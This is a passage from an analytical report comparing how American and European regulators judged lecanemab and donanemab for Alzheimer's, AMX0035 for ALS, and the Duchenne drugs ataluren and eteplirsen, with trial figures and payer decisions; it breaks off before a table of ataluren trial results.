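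Lecanemab still caused swelling in the narrower group, with about one extra case for every 13 people treated, compared with a rate of 1.3 percent among similar patients on placebo. The CHMP therefore attached conditions when it reversed its refusal on 14 November 2024. Doctors must prescribe the drug through a controlled access programme and order MRI scans before treatment starts and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses. Eisai must train health professionals, give patients an alert card, run a safety study and set up an EU-wide registry. Some members still dissented, and the EMA appended their dissent to the opinion.

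### Five months between opinion and approval

The EMA's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Kisunla* (2025) estimates that the Commission normally issues its decision 67 days after a CHMP opinion. For lecanemab, the decision took 152 days.

In January 2025, the Commission sent the matter back to the CHMP instead of approving the drug, according to *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator* (Moran, 2025). It asked whether safety information that had emerged since November called for a new opinion, and whether the committee had worded the precautions clearly enough for doctors to carry them out. In late February the CHMP replied that its opinion could stand. According to *EMA's CHMP reaffirms its decision to back Leqembi for Alzheimer's* (BioCentury, 2025), it was unusual for the agency to reopen an assessment, and at the start of March it had still not disclosed what the new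 safety data were. Outsiders therefore could not judge at the time whether the delay was prudent.

Representatives of the member states then had to vote on the Commission's draft decision. Their appeal committee met on 7 April 2025 and gave no opinion, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee "no opinion" on lecanemab* (2025). Alzheimer Europe, a federation of patients' associations, had lobbied the EU's health commissioner for approval four days earlier. An opinion requires the agreement of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither supporters nor opponents of the draft reached that threshold, so the decision returned to the Commission, which authorised lecanemab on 15 April.

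The American system has no equivalent of this stage, because FDA approvals do not go to the states for a vote. In Europe, 27 governments could reopen the scientific committee's opinion, which had reversed an earlier refusal. Too many of them withheld support for the group to reach a decision, so the Commission decided alone.

### Donanemab: refused for a small group

Donanemab's main trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, enrolled 1,736 people with early Alzheimer's disease and lasted 76 weeks. Its primary endpoint was the iADRS, a 144-point scale that combines tests of memory and thinking with ratings of everyday abilities, where lower scores are worse. CDR-SB was a secondary endpoint. Lilly also separately analysed patients with low or medium levels of tau, another protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

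Donanemab caused more ARIA than lecanemab. According to the EMA's *Assessment report Kisunla* (2025), 24.0 percent of treated patients had swelling, compared with 2.1 percent on placebo, and 31.4 percent had small bleeds, compared with 13.6 percent on placebo. Sixteen people on the drug died, as did ten on placebo. The investigators attributed three of the deaths to ARIA. Across all of Lilly's donanemab trials, seven people died of ARIA or brain haemorrhage linked to treatment.

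On 5 December 2024 the EMA consulted a group of neurology experts, who agreed unanimously that the benefit was too small to matter to patients. The difference between the two groups was 1.58 points on the iADRS for the whole trial and 0.47 on CDR-SB. In their view, published research put the smallest change a patient would notice at 5 to 9 points on the iADRS and 1 to 2 on CDR-SB. Some experts also noted that the groups had separated early and then declined almost in parallel, which is not the pattern of a drug that alters the course of the disease.

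These thresholds are hard to meet. Placebo patients worsened by about 2.4 points on CDR-SB over the year-and-a-half trial, so a drug would have to prevent between two-fifths and four-fifths of the average decline to meet a threshold of 1 to 2 points. The thresholds also describe change in one person, whereas a trial result is an average across people who may have gained a lot, a little or nothing. Only three weeks earlier, the CHMP had recommended lecanemab, whose benefit was 0.53 points on the same scale.

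Lilly first proposed excluding people with two copies of ApoE ε4, as Eisai had. The committee objected that the remaining patients would still often have ARIA, and that the exclusion would not reduce deaths, because none of the seven people who died had two copies. Lilly then limited its proposal to people with no copies, who made up 29 percent of trial participants.

This improved the safety figures but weakened the evidence that the drug worked. Among the roughly 510 patients left, the iADRS difference was 2.26 points (p = 0.10). The sample had become too small to establish a benefit, as with the shrunken trial in the first section. ARIA of either kind still affected 24.7 percent of treated patients, about twice the placebo rate, and one person in this group had died. The CHMP voted by a majority to refuse donanemab.

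### Approved for a larger one

Lilly asked for a re-examination in April 2025. It stopped seeking approval for non-carriers only and returned to its earlier proposal, which covered people with one copy or none. They made up 83 percent of the trial. On 24 July the committee recommended approval, again by a majority. The Commission authorised the drug that September.

Europe again approved fewer patients than the US had, but the group it approved for donanemab was nearly three times as large as the one it refused in March, and those patients were at greater risk. The calculation that reversed lecanemab's refusal can't explain this. The table shows the four populations on which the CHMP ruled. The CDR-SB figure for donanemab's non-carriers covers only those with low or medium tau.

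| | Lecanemab, all patients | Lecanemab, one copy or none | Donanemab, no copies | Donanemab, one copy or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 1,795 | 1,521 | about 510 | about 1,440 |
| CDR-SB, difference from placebo | −0.45 | −0.53 | −0.56 | −0.69 |
| Swelling (ARIA-E) on the drug | 12.6% | 8.9% | 15.7% | 20.6% |
| Small bleeds (ARIA-H) on the drug | 16.9% | 12.9% | 18.8% | 27.6% |
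| CHMP opinion | Refuse, July 2024 | Approve, November 2024 | Refuse, March 2025 | Approve, July 2025 |

This comparison does not show how much ARIA the committee tolerates. The committee approved a group in which a fifth of treated patients had swelling, after refusing two groups in which a smaller share did. Comparisons between separate trials are rough because the patients and scanning schedules differ, but the two donanemab columns come from the same trial.

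Part of the change came from how missing data were handled. Patients who leave a trial early have no final score, so statisticians must estimate one. The dropout rate was 7 percentage points higher on donanemab than on placebo. In March the committee preferred a method called jump to reference, which assumes that anyone who stops the drug immediately loses all benefit from it. If a patient was 0.4 points ahead when she left at month nine, her estimated score at month 18 is level with the placebo group's.

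During the re-examination the committee asked for a hybrid method. It kept the harsh assumption for patients who had died or had severe, serious or symptomatic ARIA. It assumed that everyone else kept what they had gained and then declined at the placebo rate, so the patient in the example would still be 0.4 points ahead. This is reasonable for people who left because they moved house, for example, but generous for people who left because they were getting worse, if that reason went unrecorded. With this method and the larger group, the difference was 2.65 points on the iADRS (20 percent less decline) and 0.69 on CDR-SB (28 percent), both statistically significant. Patients on the drug were also 38 percent less likely to progress to a worse stage of the disease. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the change of population.

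### The gentler start

The other change was in the dose. In TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, patients had started with three monthly doses of 700 mg. In another Lilly trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 6, some patients had 350 mg, then 700, then 1,050. The total is the same 2,100 mg, but the drug builds up more slowly. This probably helps because it removes amyloid from blood vessel walls less abruptly, so the vessels leak less.

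Among people with one copy or none, 28 of 191 patients (14.7 percent) on the gentler schedule had swelling within a year, compared with 38 of 186 (20.4 percent) on the standard one. Swelling with symptoms was also less common on the gentler schedule, at 3.1 percent compared with 4.8 percent. The trend is encouraging, but on these numbers alone the difference in swelling has a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could have produced it. The gentler schedule made the biggest difference to people with two copies, whom the European approval excludes.

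Lilly had not tested whether patients who start this way decline more slowly. The CHMP inferred that they do because both schedules delivered the same amount of drug and cleared similar amounts of plaque. The committee had refused to accept plaque clearance as evidence of benefit for aducanumab, but the inference was much safer for donanemab, which had already slowed decline in a placebo-controlled trial. The only question was whether changing the first three doses would undo that benefit.

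The committee already knew about the slower schedule when it refused the drug in March, because one of the December experts had raised it and noted the same gap in the evidence. The schedule let members who were close to the threshold for approval accept a wider group of patients, but it didn't force the reversal.

The seven deaths support the same conclusion. All seven were in the group the committee approved in July, but only one was in the group it had refused in March. The majority looked at why these patients had died. Of the four people whose deaths involved ARIA, three had severe ARIA on scans and three had high blood pressure. One had gone back on the drug after severe ARIA. Two others had suffered strokes and received clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding in a brain already damaged by ARIA. The approval therefore excludes people with poorly controlled blood pressure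 and people taking anticoagulants. Patients must stop permanently after severe ARIA, and they need scans before the second, third, fourth and seventh doses, with another at one year for those with one copy. Treatment ends when plaque has cleared or after 18 months, whichever comes first.

The CHMP took a different view of who was in danger from each drug. For lecanemab it sorted patients by gene. For donanemab it kept the gene rule but relied more on blood pressure, other medicines and vigilant doctors. The absence of deaths among two-copy carriers is weak evidence that the gene doesn't matter for the worst outcomes. If these carriers made up 17 percent of all treated patients and had the same risk of dying as everyone else, there would be about a 27 percent chance that none of the seven deaths occurred among them.

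Sixteen members signed a dissent, including Peter Mol, who had led the first assessment, and Daniela Philadelphy, who had led the re-examination. The majority was thin, since the committee has 27 national members and only a few others. The dissenters thought that a single trial should be especially compelling and that this one wasn't. They calculated that the true slowing on the primary endpoint could be less than 10 percent, and objected that the majority relied on secondary scales that happened to look better. They also noted that 28.8 percent of patients would have ARIA of some kind even on the gentler schedule. In their view, scans and patient cards would help doctors choose and inform patients but would not make the drug itself safer.

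That last point is too strong, because a scan that leads a doctor to stop treatment can prevent harm. But this depends on doctors and hospitals doing what the approval requires, and neither trial could test whether they would. The EMA's experts doubted that a card carried by the patient would work in an emergency room, where a confused patient who appears to be having a stroke may get a clot-dissolving drug within the hour.

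### Other regulators, and the first years of use

The United States and Japan allow donanemab for patients of any ApoE status. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licensed both drugs in 2024, but not for people with two copies of ApoE4. It approved lecanemab in August, a month after the CHMP refused it and three months before the CHMP recommended it with the same restriction. Australia's regulator refused lecanemab in 2024 and approved it the following year, also for people with one copy or none.

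The regulators mostly agree that the drugs slow decline a little, but disagree about whether a high-risk patient may accept the risk. The American position has some merit, because a rule based on genes can't distinguish between people who would accept serious side effects to put off dementia and people who would accept none while their lives were still good. Patient organisations heard both views, according to feedback the EMA collected. But a two-copy carrier considering lecanemab faces a one-in-three chance of brain swelling for a benefit that the trial could not show in such carriers, and that choice is hard to explain to someone with a failing memory.

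Experience since approval has mainly led to closer monitoring. In August 2025 the FDA added an MRI scan before the third infusion of lecanemab (FDA, 2025). Its staff had noticed six deaths from brain swelling early in treatment and then reviewed 101 serious cases. Of these, 65 occurred before the fifth infusion, when the label called for the first follow-up scan. Four of the six people who died developed symptoms just after the third infusion, so the swelling had probably begun earlier. Only one of the six had no symptoms when a routine scan found the swelling.

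Those numbers come largely from voluntary reports, so they can't show how common serious swelling is or how many deaths the extra scan will prevent. They do show a weakness in the original American label's scanning schedule, and the CHMP's November 2024 conditions for Europe called for follow-up scans at the same three points. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia's regulator approved Eisai's *Direct Healthcare Professional Communication* (2025), a letter telling doctors there about the risk and an updated scanning schedule.

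The EU's review of lecanemab for the six months to July 2025 included three deaths from large brain haemorrhages. In the EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation* (2026), the CHMP asked Eisai to update the patient leaflet to match the warnings doctors already had, and found the benefit-risk balance unchanged.

Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, reopened a dispute about efficacy in April 2026 with an analysis of 17 trials and 20,342 participants. The reviewers called the effect of anti-amyloid antibodies on thinking and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer's drugs 'probably' not effective* (2026). But 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that failed or that companies withdrew, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws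 Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026).

The review averages lecanemab and donanemab with antibodies that cleared little plaque. That is a fair way to test whether antibodies against amyloid work as a class, but a poor way to tell whether these two do, and the review gives no reason to revise the differences of roughly half a point in their own trials. The review also judges that effects of this size don't matter to patients, which is a separate claim and essentially the one the EMA's experts made about donanemab.

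### Approval without payment

Approval in Europe leaves payment to each country, and for these two drugs most of the payers whose decisions are known have said no.

In England that decision belongs to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which weighs a treatment's benefits to patients and their carers against its cost to the National Health Service (NHS). NICE turned down donanemab as soon as the MHRA licensed it, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly to appeal after CHMP rejects Alzheimer's drug Kisunla*, because regular infusions and intensive monitoring cost too much for such a small benefit. In June 2025 NICE rejected both drugs in a third round of draft guidance. Its committee reasoned that paying for them could displace treatments that help patients far more, and cited the lack of long-term evidence.

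Both companies appealed, and panels heard their cases in January 2026. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reported that the panels upheld several complaints. They found that Eisai had not had enough time to respond to the NHS's estimates of infusion costs. They also faulted how the committee had valued the disease's effect on carers' quality of life, which matters a great deal for a drug whose main promise is a few more months of independence. NICE had to reconsider, and one manufacturer expected it to apply the higher cost limits NICE had announced that March, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (2026).

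The committee met again on 8 July 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reported that at the end of that month Lilly was still in talks with NICE, and the NHS in England was discussing a commercial agreement with Eisai. In November the NHS still did not routinely fund either drug, and former prime minister David Cameron joined dementia specialists in calling for a dedicated fund, according to BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*.

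Spain's pricing commission refused to fund the drugs in July 2026 and rejected the companies' objections in October, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026). Italy and France had also refused to fund them, the Spanish news site reported in *El 'no' a los nuevos tratamientos para el alzhéimer condicionará a Europa* (2026). Spanish neurologists complained that the country would now have no data of its own from ordinary practice. This matters because the companies' registries need patients to show whether doctors can manage ARIA outside a trial, one of the main things the CHMP wanted to learn from them.

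The number of patients may be modest even where a health system pays for treatment. Germany's research centre for neurodegenerative diseases (DZNE) estimated in *European Medicines Agency recommends approval of Alzheimer's drug Donanemab* (2025) that up to 20,000 Germans a year would both qualify for treatment and want it, about a tenth of those with early disease and an eligible genotype.

On 25 November 2026 Denmark's Medicines Council, which advises the country's hospitals on new drugs, declined to recommend a new Alzheimer's medicine, citing mainly the risk of serious side effects (Lassen, 2026, *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke medicin mod Alzheimers*). NICE had accepted the regulators' verdict on safety but objected that the benefit was too small for the price. The Danish council reconsidered safety, which in Europe is supposed to be the CHMP's job.

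## AMX0035 for ALS: a split settled by a later trial

A much larger trial eventually answered the question that had divided the agencies over AMX0035, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The FDA approved the drug on 29 September 2022. The CHMP recommended refusal on 22 June 2023 and again, after a re-examination, on 12 October 2023. Both agencies relied on a single trial of 137 patients, called CENTAUR, and on a later analysis of those patients' survival. The larger trial, PHOENIX, was under way throughout, but its results came out only in March 2024. They showed no benefit.

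ALS destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Patients gradually lose the ability to walk, speak, swallow and breathe, and most die within three to five years of their first symptoms. In 2022 the two approved treatments in the United States were riluzole, which extends life by about three months, and edaravone, which slowed the loss of function by a third in a six-month trial. AMX0035 is a bitter powder, taken in water, that combines sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol. The American company Amylyx hoped the two drugs would together protect nerve cells. It sold AMX0035 as Relyvrio in the United States and Albrioza in Canada, and planned to use the Canadian name in Europe.

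### One small trial

CENTAUR's investigators randomly assigned 89 patients to the drug and 48 to a placebo for 24 weeks. They chose people whose disease was likely to progress quickly, so that any effect would show up sooner. The primary endpoint was the rate of decline on the ALSFRS-R, a scale on which doctors rate 12 abilities, such as speaking, walking and breathing, from 0 to 4, so a healthy person scores 48. At week 24 the estimated average was 29.1 on the drug and 26.7 on placebo, a difference of 2.32 points (p = 0.034). Patients on the drug declined about 25 percent more slowly.

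After the 24 weeks, 90 patients moved into an extension in which everyone took the drug. Amylyx later used death records to establish whether 136 of the 137 original patients were still alive. Those who had started on the drug lived a median of 23.5 months after joining the trial, compared with 18.7 months for those who had started on placebo (p = 0.048). Amylyx argued that the true benefit was probably larger than this 4.8-month difference, since most of the placebo group had eventually taken the drug.

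Paganoni, Macklin and Hendrix (2020) reported the 24-week results in *Trial of Sodium Phenylbutyrate–Taurursodiol for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* and concluded that longer and larger trials were necessary. According to Alzforum's *Micro Nudge*, two neurology researchers wrote in an accompanying editorial that they hoped for a confirmatory trial, and there were already efforts to push the FDA towards approval.

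### The FDA's own objections

FDA reviewers advised Amylyx in 2016, before the trial began, to use an analysis called a joint rank test. It ranks patients who die below all those who survive, with the earliest deaths lowest, and ranks the survivors by how much function they have lost. Amylyx instead compared rates of decline, and patients who died stopped contributing scores. Five patients on the drug and two on placebo died during the 24 weeks. Two of the five died before anyone had scored them a second time, so the main analysis excluded them.

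Amylyx's method also assumed that patients decline at a constant rate. In its briefing for outside advisers, the FDA (2022) tested how much the result depended on such choices.

| Analysis of CENTAUR at week 24 | Difference from placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Amylyx's planned analysis | 2.32 points | 0.034 |
| Amylyx's planned back-up, which allows a curved decline | 1.68 points | 0.11 |
| FDA analysis with no assumed shape of decline | 1.86 points | 0.075 |
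| Planned analysis without one site, which had 13 patients | 1.90 points | 0.10 |
| Joint rank test, including all deaths | (ranks, not points) | 0.079 |

All of these analyses favour the drug, but only the first is statistically significant. Amylyx's own joint rank test gave p = 0.037, but it assumed that patients who left the trial stayed at their last recorded score, which is implausible in a disease that only gets worse.

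The reviewers also found problems with how the trial was run. A shipping problem left the sites without placebo at the start, so the first 18 patients all received the drug and the next nine all received placebo. During the trial, 16 percent of the drug group began taking riluzole or edaravone, compared with 4 percent of the placebo group, which could have made AMX0035 look better than it was. Some patients may have guessed what they were getting from the drug's taste and its effects on the stomach, although Amylyx had added a bittering agent to the placebo.

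The survival result was fragile too. Amylyx had planned to analyse deaths together with hospitalisations and tracheostomies (operations to open the windpipe), and decided to analyse deaths alone only after seeing early survival data. Including five more deaths that occurred after the cut-off date of 1 March 2021 raised the p-value from 0.048 to 0.11.

### Two votes and a promise

FDA officials told Amylyx in 2020, and again in February 2021, that it would probably need another trial. But after seeing the survival claims, they invited the company to apply without waiting for PHOENIX. Amylyx applied in October 2021. On 30 March 2022 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the trial and its extension established that the drug was effective. Four members voted yes and six voted no.

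Amylyx then submitted more analyses, and the FDA extended its review by three months to consider them. One compared survival on the drug with the predictions of a model built from the records of more than 10,000 European patients. The model predicted a median survival of 13.6 months for the drug group, whose observed median was 23.5 months. Another analysis estimated how long the placebo patients would have lived if they had never switched to the drug, and put the drug's survival benefit at 9.7 months. Amylyx also submitted biological measurements from a trial of AMX0035 in Alzheimer's disease.

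FDA staff objected that the company had only reanalysed old CENTAUR data and that the 9.7-month estimate rested on untestable assumptions. The European model was also a poor basis for comparison. The 14 placebo patients who never entered the extension, and so never took the drug, lived a median of 15.2 months, longer than the model predicted for the drug group. Most of the 14 had left the trial early and had started it in worse condition than the other placebo patients.

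The committee met again on 7 September. Pink Sheet's *Tolerating False Positives* described both the second meeting in the same review and Billy Dunn's opening remarks as unusual. Dunn, who had also backed aducanumab, spoke for about 35 minutes and outlined a possible case for approval despite the flaws in the data, but stressed that the agency had not decided. The staff's briefing cited riluzole as a precedent. The FDA had approved that drug in 1995 using a different statistical test, after neither of its two trials reached significance with the planned analysis (p = 0.12 and 0.076).

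Amylyx promised during the meeting to withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed, though Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* described this as only "sort of" a promise. The committee then voted in favour. Public Citizen urged the FDA to reject the drug anyway, noting that the agency itself had published 22 cases in which mid-stage and late-stage trials gave different results.

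Six days later the FDA approved the drug. Pink Sheet's *Regulatory Flexibility* (2022) reported that officials counted CENTAUR as the one adequate trial and the survival data as the confirmatory evidence, and accepted a "degree of residual uncertainty". They reasoned that function and survival "capture distinct concepts", according to Pink Sheet's *What 'Confirmatory Evidence' Does US FDA Need*. Amylyx had calculated a correlation of only 19 percent between the two, which gives this some support. But both results came from the same 137 patients. If the early shipping problem or chance had put hardier people in the drug group, both results would have been biased in the drug's favor.

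In *A Historic Day in Drug Development* (2022), lawyers at FDA Law Blog welcomed the decision as a model for other rare diseases. The FDA granted ordinary rather than accelerated approval because function and survival measure patients' benefit directly. It therefore could not use the withdrawal procedure for accelerated approvals, which made the company's promise more important.

### Refusal in Europe

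Amylyx asked the EMA for a conditional marketing authorisation, according to Medthority (2023). The EMA refused for two main reasons, according to its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Albrioza* (2023). CENTAUR did not convincingly show that the drug slowed the disease, and the survival data were unreliable because of how the company had collected and analysed them. The CHMP had consulted neurologists and patient representatives. During the re-examination, it consulted neurologists again, considered submissions from ALS patient associations, and reached the same conclusion.

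The FDA's reviewers had raised largely the same objections a year earlier. The agencies differed on how much doubt to accept for a fatal disease, and the law did not force them to reach different verdicts. The FDA's staff had told their advisers that a European conditional authorisation, unlike an American approval, does not require substantial evidence of effectiveness, so Amylyx failed in Europe on what was in principle the easier route.

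The agencies also decided at different times. In September 2022 the FDA expected PHOENIX to finish in late 2023 or early 2024, more than a year away. By the CHMP's final opinion, Amylyx expected results in mid-2024, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *EMA rejects Amylyx's ALS drug MAA following reevaluation*, so the EMA was asking patients to wait less time. The company's European head replied that patients had "no time to wait".

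### PHOENIX

PHOENIX enrolled 664 people, 83 percent of them in Europe, and gave 397 the drug and 267 a placebo for 48 weeks. It admitted patients with less certain diagnoses and slower disease than CENTAUR did, and its main analysis accounted for deaths. Van den Berg, Paganoni and colleagues report in *Results From the Global Phase 3 Trial Evaluating Sodium Phenylbutyrate and Ursodoxicoltaurine* that patients lost 14.98 points on the drug and 15.32 on placebo, a difference of 0.34 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.22 to 1.91, p = 0.667). Within the 48 weeks, 18 percent of the drug group and 19 percent of the placebo group died.

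If the drug had slowed decline by 25 percent, as in CENTAUR, the difference would have been about 3.8 points, twice the upper end of that interval. PHOENIX therefore nearly ruled out an effect that large in its population as a whole.

PHOENIX is less conclusive about patients like those in CENTAUR. The investigators had planned a separate analysis of the 168 who met CENTAUR's entry criteria, and in that group the drug was ahead by 2.01 points, with an interval from −1.31 to 5.33. That range includes both no benefit and a large one. The difference between this group and the other patients could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the drug helped fast-declining patients. *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a review, lists other possible explanations for the trials' different results, including PHOENIX's longer duration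 and more varied population. The simplest explanation for CENTAUR's result is chance, combined with the problems the FDA's staff had found.

PHOENIX also had weaknesses. More than 40 percent of participants stopped follow-up before week 48, although the proportions were almost the same in both groups. The FDA's approval caused some of these departures, since 50 of the 112 American participants left to take the commercial drug.

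In PHOENIX, AMX0035 lowered blood levels of YKL-40, a protein linked to inflammation, by 12 percent compared with placebo, and it had lowered the same protein in the earlier ALS and Alzheimer's trials. Patients in that trial did not benefit, which is a reason for caution about judging such drugs by a biological marker. A trial in another brain disease, progressive supranuclear palsy, also stopped after finding no benefit, according to *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration therapeutic development pipeline* (2026).

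Amylyx (2024) announced the trial's failure on 8 March 2024. Its first statement left open what it would do, but within about a month it began withdrawing the drug in the United States and Canada. Patients already taking the drug on 4 April could continue free of charge, according to van den Berg's *Results From a Global Phase 3 Trial Evaluating an Oral, Fixed-Dose Combination*. Robert Bowser, an ALS researcher who had studied the drug's effects on blood markers, told MDedge that the company deserved credit for keeping its promise.

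### Was the FDA wrong?

PHOENIX supports the CHMP's reading of CENTAUR, which the FDA's own reviewers shared. Whether the FDA should have refused the drug in September 2022 is a harder question, because nobody then knew whether it worked, and a patient like those in CENTAUR had nearly an even chance of dying before the PHOENIX results came out. Those results came 17 months after the approval, and 48 percent of CENTAUR's placebo group had died within 18 months of joining.

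Suppose such a patient thought the drug had a one-in-three chance of working and adding 4.8 months. The expected gain from taking it would be 1.6 months. In CENTAUR the main side effects were diarrhoea, nausea and other stomach trouble, and about 20 percent of patients on the drug stopped taking it because of adverse events, compared with 10 percent on placebo. Many people with ALS would reasonably accept that trade-off, and the later result doesn't make their choice foolish.

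The FDA, however, had to decide whether there was substantial evidence that the drug worked, and a one-in-three chance falls well short of that. Its draft guidance allowed "a somewhat greater risk" of a false positive when patients have few alternatives, but officials never published the probability they had in mind. Without that number, one failed trial can't show whether they judged badly. Half of all drugs with an even chance of working will fail, and the FDA's staff had warned before the approval that PHOENIX might contradict the decision.

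The better criticism of the FDA is based on what its officials knew in September 2022. They knew that the main result lost significance under several reasonable analyses, and that the confirmatory evidence came from the same patients. Their decision also set a precedent. If a company can win full approval on evidence like this, it has less reason to pay for a larger trial, and patients who fall ill later may never learn whether their drug works.

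Without approval, some patients could still have received AMX0035. They could try to join PHOENIX, where they had a 60 percent chance of being given the drug, and Amylyx was also supplying it outside trials to some people whose symptoms had begun at least three years earlier. But neither route could have reached most of the roughly 16,000 Americans with ALS, so a refusal would have left many without a drug they wanted to try.

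Europe's slower decision probably helped the later trial, PHOENIX, produce an answer. The last patient joined in about February 2023, so many participants were still in the 48-week comparison when the CHMP first refused the drug that June. Nearly half of the American participants left once they could get the drug from a pharmacy. If the EMA had also approved it early, some of the 552 Europeans would probably have left too.

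## Two Duchenne drugs: each agency approved the one the other refused

For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys, the FDA and the EU each approved a drug that the other did not. The EU authorised ataluren (Translarna) in 2014 and left it on sale until 2025, while the FDA never approved it. The FDA approved eteplirsen (Exondys 51) in 2016, and the CHMP refused it in 2018. The European side looks stricter in the Alzheimer's and ALS disputes, where the FDA approved drugs that the CHMP refused, at least at first.

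The agencies had nearly the same evidence on each drug, though they seldom ruled at the same time. When the FDA turned ataluren away in 2011, the American company developing it, PTC Therapeutics, had completed one placebo-controlled trial of the drug in Duchenne, and the CHMP relied on the same trial in 2014. In 2016 both agencies also had a second trial, which had failed, and they still disagreed. Eteplirsen's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys in its applications to both agencies.

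### The disease and the walking test

Boys with Duchenne lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscles as they contract and relax. The boys weaken from early childhood, can lose the ability to walk as early as ten, and usually die in their twenties, when the heart or breathing muscles fail.

Both drugs are attempts to get muscle cells to make dystrophin, but in boys with different genetic faults. In about 13 percent of patients, a "nonsense" mutation puts a stop signal in the middle of the dystrophin gene, so the cell stops making the protein partway through. PTC designed ataluren to make the cell read past the false stop. Eteplirsen is for boys who are missing a stretch of the gene, which causes the cell to misread the rest. The drug makes the cell skip one more segment, exon 51, so that it can read the remainder correctly and make a shortened dystrophin.

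Trials usually used the six-minute walk test, which measures how far a boy can walk in six minutes. Patients in ataluren's first trial started at an average of about 357 metres, some 60 percent of the normal distance for their age and height. Boys who start above 350 metres tend to change little within a year, while those who start below it tend to decline steeply, so a trial's average change depends heavily on which boys it enrols.

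### Ataluren's first trial

*Ataluren treatment of patients with nonsense mutation dystrophinopathy* (Bushby, Finkel and colleagues, 2014) reports a phase 2b trial of 174 patients aged 5 to 20. Each received a low dose, double that dose or a placebo for 48 weeks. The investigators hoped for a difference of 30 metres in six-minute walking distance. Patients on the low dose lost 12.9 metres and those on placebo lost 42.6, a gap of 29.7 metres. This almost matched the target, but the p-value was 0.149 because results varied so much between patients. If the standard deviation had been 50 metres, as the investigators had assumed, the p-value would have been about 0.002. The double dose did no better than placebo.

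The investigators then changed the statistical model and, for two boys who had injured their legs before the starting test, used earlier screening results instead. The gap became 31.3 metres (p = 0.056), still just short of statistical significance. The most striking result was in patients who had started below 350 metres, where the low dose was ahead by 68.2 metres (p = 0.005).

In May 2011 the FDA sent PTC a refusal-to-file letter, which meant it would not begin a full review. PTC appealed without success.

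The CHMP was also unconvinced at first, and on 23 January 2014 it recommended refusal because the trial had missed its goal, other measures gave only limited support, and PTC had not explained how the drug's effect changed with the dose. Four months later, after a re-examination, it recommended a conditional marketing authorisation, the EU's renewable one-year approval. The EMA's *Positive opinion on the marketing authorisation for Translarna (ataluren)* (2014) shows that PTC had submitted new analyses of the old trial but no new trial. The committee now saw some evidence that the low dose worked and found the mechanism plausible. It had no safety concerns, and PTC was already recruiting for a larger trial. The Commission authorised the drug on 31 July 2014.

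The evidence of benefit was weak, especially since doubling the dose didn't help. But the drug seemed safe, the boys had no alternative and results from a larger trial were on their way, so a temporary approval was a reasonable bet. Whether it stayed reasonable depended on what the committee would do if that trial failed.

### Renewed after a failure

The phase 3 trial did fail. *Ataluren in patients with nonsense mutation Duchenne muscular dystrophy (ACT DMD)* (2017) reports that it enrolled 230 boys aged 7 to 16 and gave them the low dose or a placebo for 48 weeks. Boys on ataluren lost 47.7 metres of six-minute walk distance and boys on placebo lost 60.7, a difference of 13.0 metres that was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

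The investigators had planned to analyse the boys in three groups, by how far they could walk at the start. Those who began between 300 and 400 metres did 42.9 metres better on ataluren than on placebo (p = 0.007). Those who began below 300 metres did 7.7 metres worse, and those above 400 did 9.5 metres worse, though chance could easily explain both results. If the drug were useless, the probability that at least one of the three groups would differ from placebo as clearly as the middle one did would be only about 2 percent, so the finding deserved a test. But the boys who began below 300 metres gained nothing, whereas in the phase 2b trial the weakest walkers had seemed to gain most.

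In February 2016 the FDA again refused to file PTC's application. PTC lost another appeal, then used a procedure called filing over protest, which obliges the agency to review an application it has refused to file. FDA staff had called the main trials "clearly and convincingly negative", according to Pink Sheet's *Once More Unto The Breach*. In their briefing for the outside advisers, they criticized the large number of exploratory analyses, often done after the company had seen which patients got the drug, BioWorld reported. At the meeting in September 2017, ten of the eleven advisers judged the data inconclusive but said the drug might work, according to the Muscular Dystrophy Association. The FDA rejected the drug the next month.

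The CHMP had results from the same two trials when it renewed the authorisation in November 2016. According to HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, the committee thought the data still indicated that ataluren slowed the disease and raised no major safety concerns. But it wanted stronger evidence, so it ordered PTC to run a new 18-month placebo-controlled trial. The renewal was important to PTC because ataluren brought in all of its product revenue, BioPharma Dive reported.

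Here the two agencies came closest to judging the same evidence at the same time, and they reached very different conclusions. FDA staff discounted the subgroup finding because it came from a failed trial. The CHMP considered it a reason to keep the drug available and test the idea properly. The committee was right that the idea was worth testing, but it is much harder to see why a promising subgroup also justified continued sales.

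The Commission renewed the authorisation eight times between 2015 and 2022, according to the EMA's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation*. During those years the due date for the new trial moved from 2021 to September 2022. In May 2018 the CHMP widened the approval from boys aged five and over to those aged two and over.

### Four votes to end one authorisation

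The new trial, Study 041, enrolled 360 boys and ran for 72 weeks before everyone moved to ataluren. Its main analysis covered the 185 boys whose walking was already in decline, the group in which the CHMP expected the drug to work best. The table shows its result, as reported in the EMA's October 2024 announcement, *Translarna*, alongside those of the earlier trials.

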